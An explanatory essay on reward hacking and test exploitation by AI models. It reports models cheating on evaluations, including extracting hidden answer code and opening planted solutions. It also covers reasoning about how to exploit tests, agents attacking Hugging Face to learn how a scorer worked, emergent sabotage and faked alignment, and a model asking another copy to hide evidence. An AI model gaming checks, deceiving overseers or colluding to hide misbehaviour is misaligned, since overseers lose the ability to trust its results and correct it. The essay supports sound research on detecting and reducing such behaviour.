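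In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

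| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but that may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for some of the longest tasks, and the estimate's upper limit then exceeds five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gives a figure far beyond the longest task in the suite. METR considers none of the three estimates reliable. It judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

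### Exploiting a test and wanting the score

A model may exploit a test out of habit, repeating actions that raised its score in training. Or it may have acquired the aim of getting a high score, and choose whatever actions will achieve that. Closing a loophole makes the habit useless, but a model that has this aim will look for another loophole.

In a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming the second explanation. The training program uses the reward to change the network, and the network doesn't have to represent the reward at all. This strengthens the processing that led to the rewarded action. A model would come to have reward as a goal only if processing related to reward often led to success during training. The argument resembles the earlier point that people carry out evolved habits instead of trying to maximise their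 fitness.

Experiments published the same year by Lauro Langosco and colleagues fit this view. They trained a network on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the network still jumped skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. The score correctly rewarded only reaching the coin, but in training a network that headed for the end of the level would score as well as one that headed for the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

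The searches in Gui's study would be another case of goal misgeneralisation if Gui is right about their cause. A habit that worked on tasks that leaked their answers would have persisted on tasks that didn't. But unlike the CoinRun network, language models have learned about rewards and programmers from text, so they are much more likely to reason about how somebody will score their work.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked how such reasoning developed. They trained a model with 14 billion weights on programming problems, using an incomplete test with three known loopholes. At intervals, they showed the model the same solutions each time and asked whether each was correct, whether the test would accept it, and why. Two other language models graded its replies.

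| What appeared in training | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution was correct | 27 |
| Predicting what the test would accept | 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the difference | 103 |
| Exploits in at least 25% of answers | 164 |

The model's explanations of its exploits also changed. At step 40, its reasoning described 82% of a fixed set of exploits as correct solutions. By step 200 that had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases its reasoning described the answer as wrong. In one example, the model wrote that its program didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests.

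Beigi and colleagues then replaced the faulty test with a complete one partway through training. Exploits fell from 40% of answers to 3%, but the model could still explain the old loopholes about as well as before. When they brought the faulty test back, exploits reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

That knowledge isn't the same as wanting a high score, because any good programmer can point out what a test fails to check. But it does seem to contribute to the exploits. When the researchers suppressed the activity patterns linked to it, exploits fell by 26 percentage points while performance on ordinary coding questions hardly changed. So in language models, thoughts about the test can lead to success during training, and Turner's argument allows a model to start wanting reward under that condition.

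When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the third. Training continued throughout and could have strengthened the third exploit in the ordinary way, even though the switch looks like the behaviour of a system that wants the score.

Confusion about the rules can't explain all of this behaviour. METR (2025) found that models it tested cheated even though they knew it went against what users wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises work by METR and Redwood Research, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. A fixed habit doesn't explain that well, because the agents were trying to find out something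 new about the test.

These cases suggest that at least some models now pursue a passing score as a goal within a task, but they don't show that a model cares about scores in general. Similarly, a student may cheat to pass one exam without caring about exams at other times.

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, examined whether exploiting tests affects a model's other behaviour. The researchers made sure a model knew about such exploits, then trained it on coding tasks with known loopholes. According to Thaman's summary, a model that learned to exploit the tests could also start to sabotage work or fake agreement with its developers' aims in other settings.

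Anthropic also found that the wider effect largely disappeared when it told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, though the model still learned the exploits. The score alone therefore doesn't determine what a model learns. A model may learn to break rules if it broke one to pass, but may learn only a trick for coding tasks if it had permission. This supports Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever led to it. It is less comforting about the result of training, because reward may strengthen something worse than a desire for a high score.

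### What lowered the rates

Simple changes to a test can remove most exploits. Thaman moved the grading files out of the model's reach, checked intermediate steps and required a stricter answer format. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed stayed at about 83%. The 6.5% starting rate is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 models' main rates, but the drop to 0.8% is large from either figure.

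Held-out tests are a less dependable way to find exploits. Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten test cases for each problem and looked for programs that passed the visible cases but failed the others. Some legitimate programs failed because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three times, a rough guess by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all the tests. A language model that read the programs was better at finding exploits.

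Training can also lower exploit rates. Successive generations of Anthropic's models had lower rates on EvilGenie, and Opus 4.8 had almost no exploits in Gui's study, even though the other models had the same tools and instructions. Neither study shows which part of Anthropic's training made the difference. Still, training on automatic tests does not inevitably lead to high exploit rates.

### How much a low rate shows

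A model with a measured exploit rate of zero in Thaman's benchmark could still exploit tests about 1% of the time, because each model produced only about 275 scored results. At a 1% rate, a model has a 6% chance of producing no exploits in that many results.

The larger problem is that developers train new models with known exploits in mind. A low exploit rate on existing benchmarks could therefore mean that a model has learned to do what users want, or that it has learned which shortcuts people look for. Some models' low rates didn't last on Thaman's harder tasks or in Roth and colleagues' games with planted bugs, which favours the second explanation for those models. Gabor and colleagues couldn't rule out that exploits had moved to harder tasks than theirs.

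Evidence from the Claude models is mixed. Opus 4.8 did well on private tasks that its developers had probably not seen, which suggests that its good behaviour isn't limited to famous benchmarks. Its successor, Opus 5, did worse on at least one terminal task. After a warning about a possible information leak, it opened the planted solution to see which method to use. Its reasoning included the argument that a method was different from an answer.

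METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look good, and its monitoring had caught several incidents, so METR expected OpenAI to notice more serious faults too. METR might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. According to METR, pre-release tests can't settle whether a model that shows few faults really has few, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.
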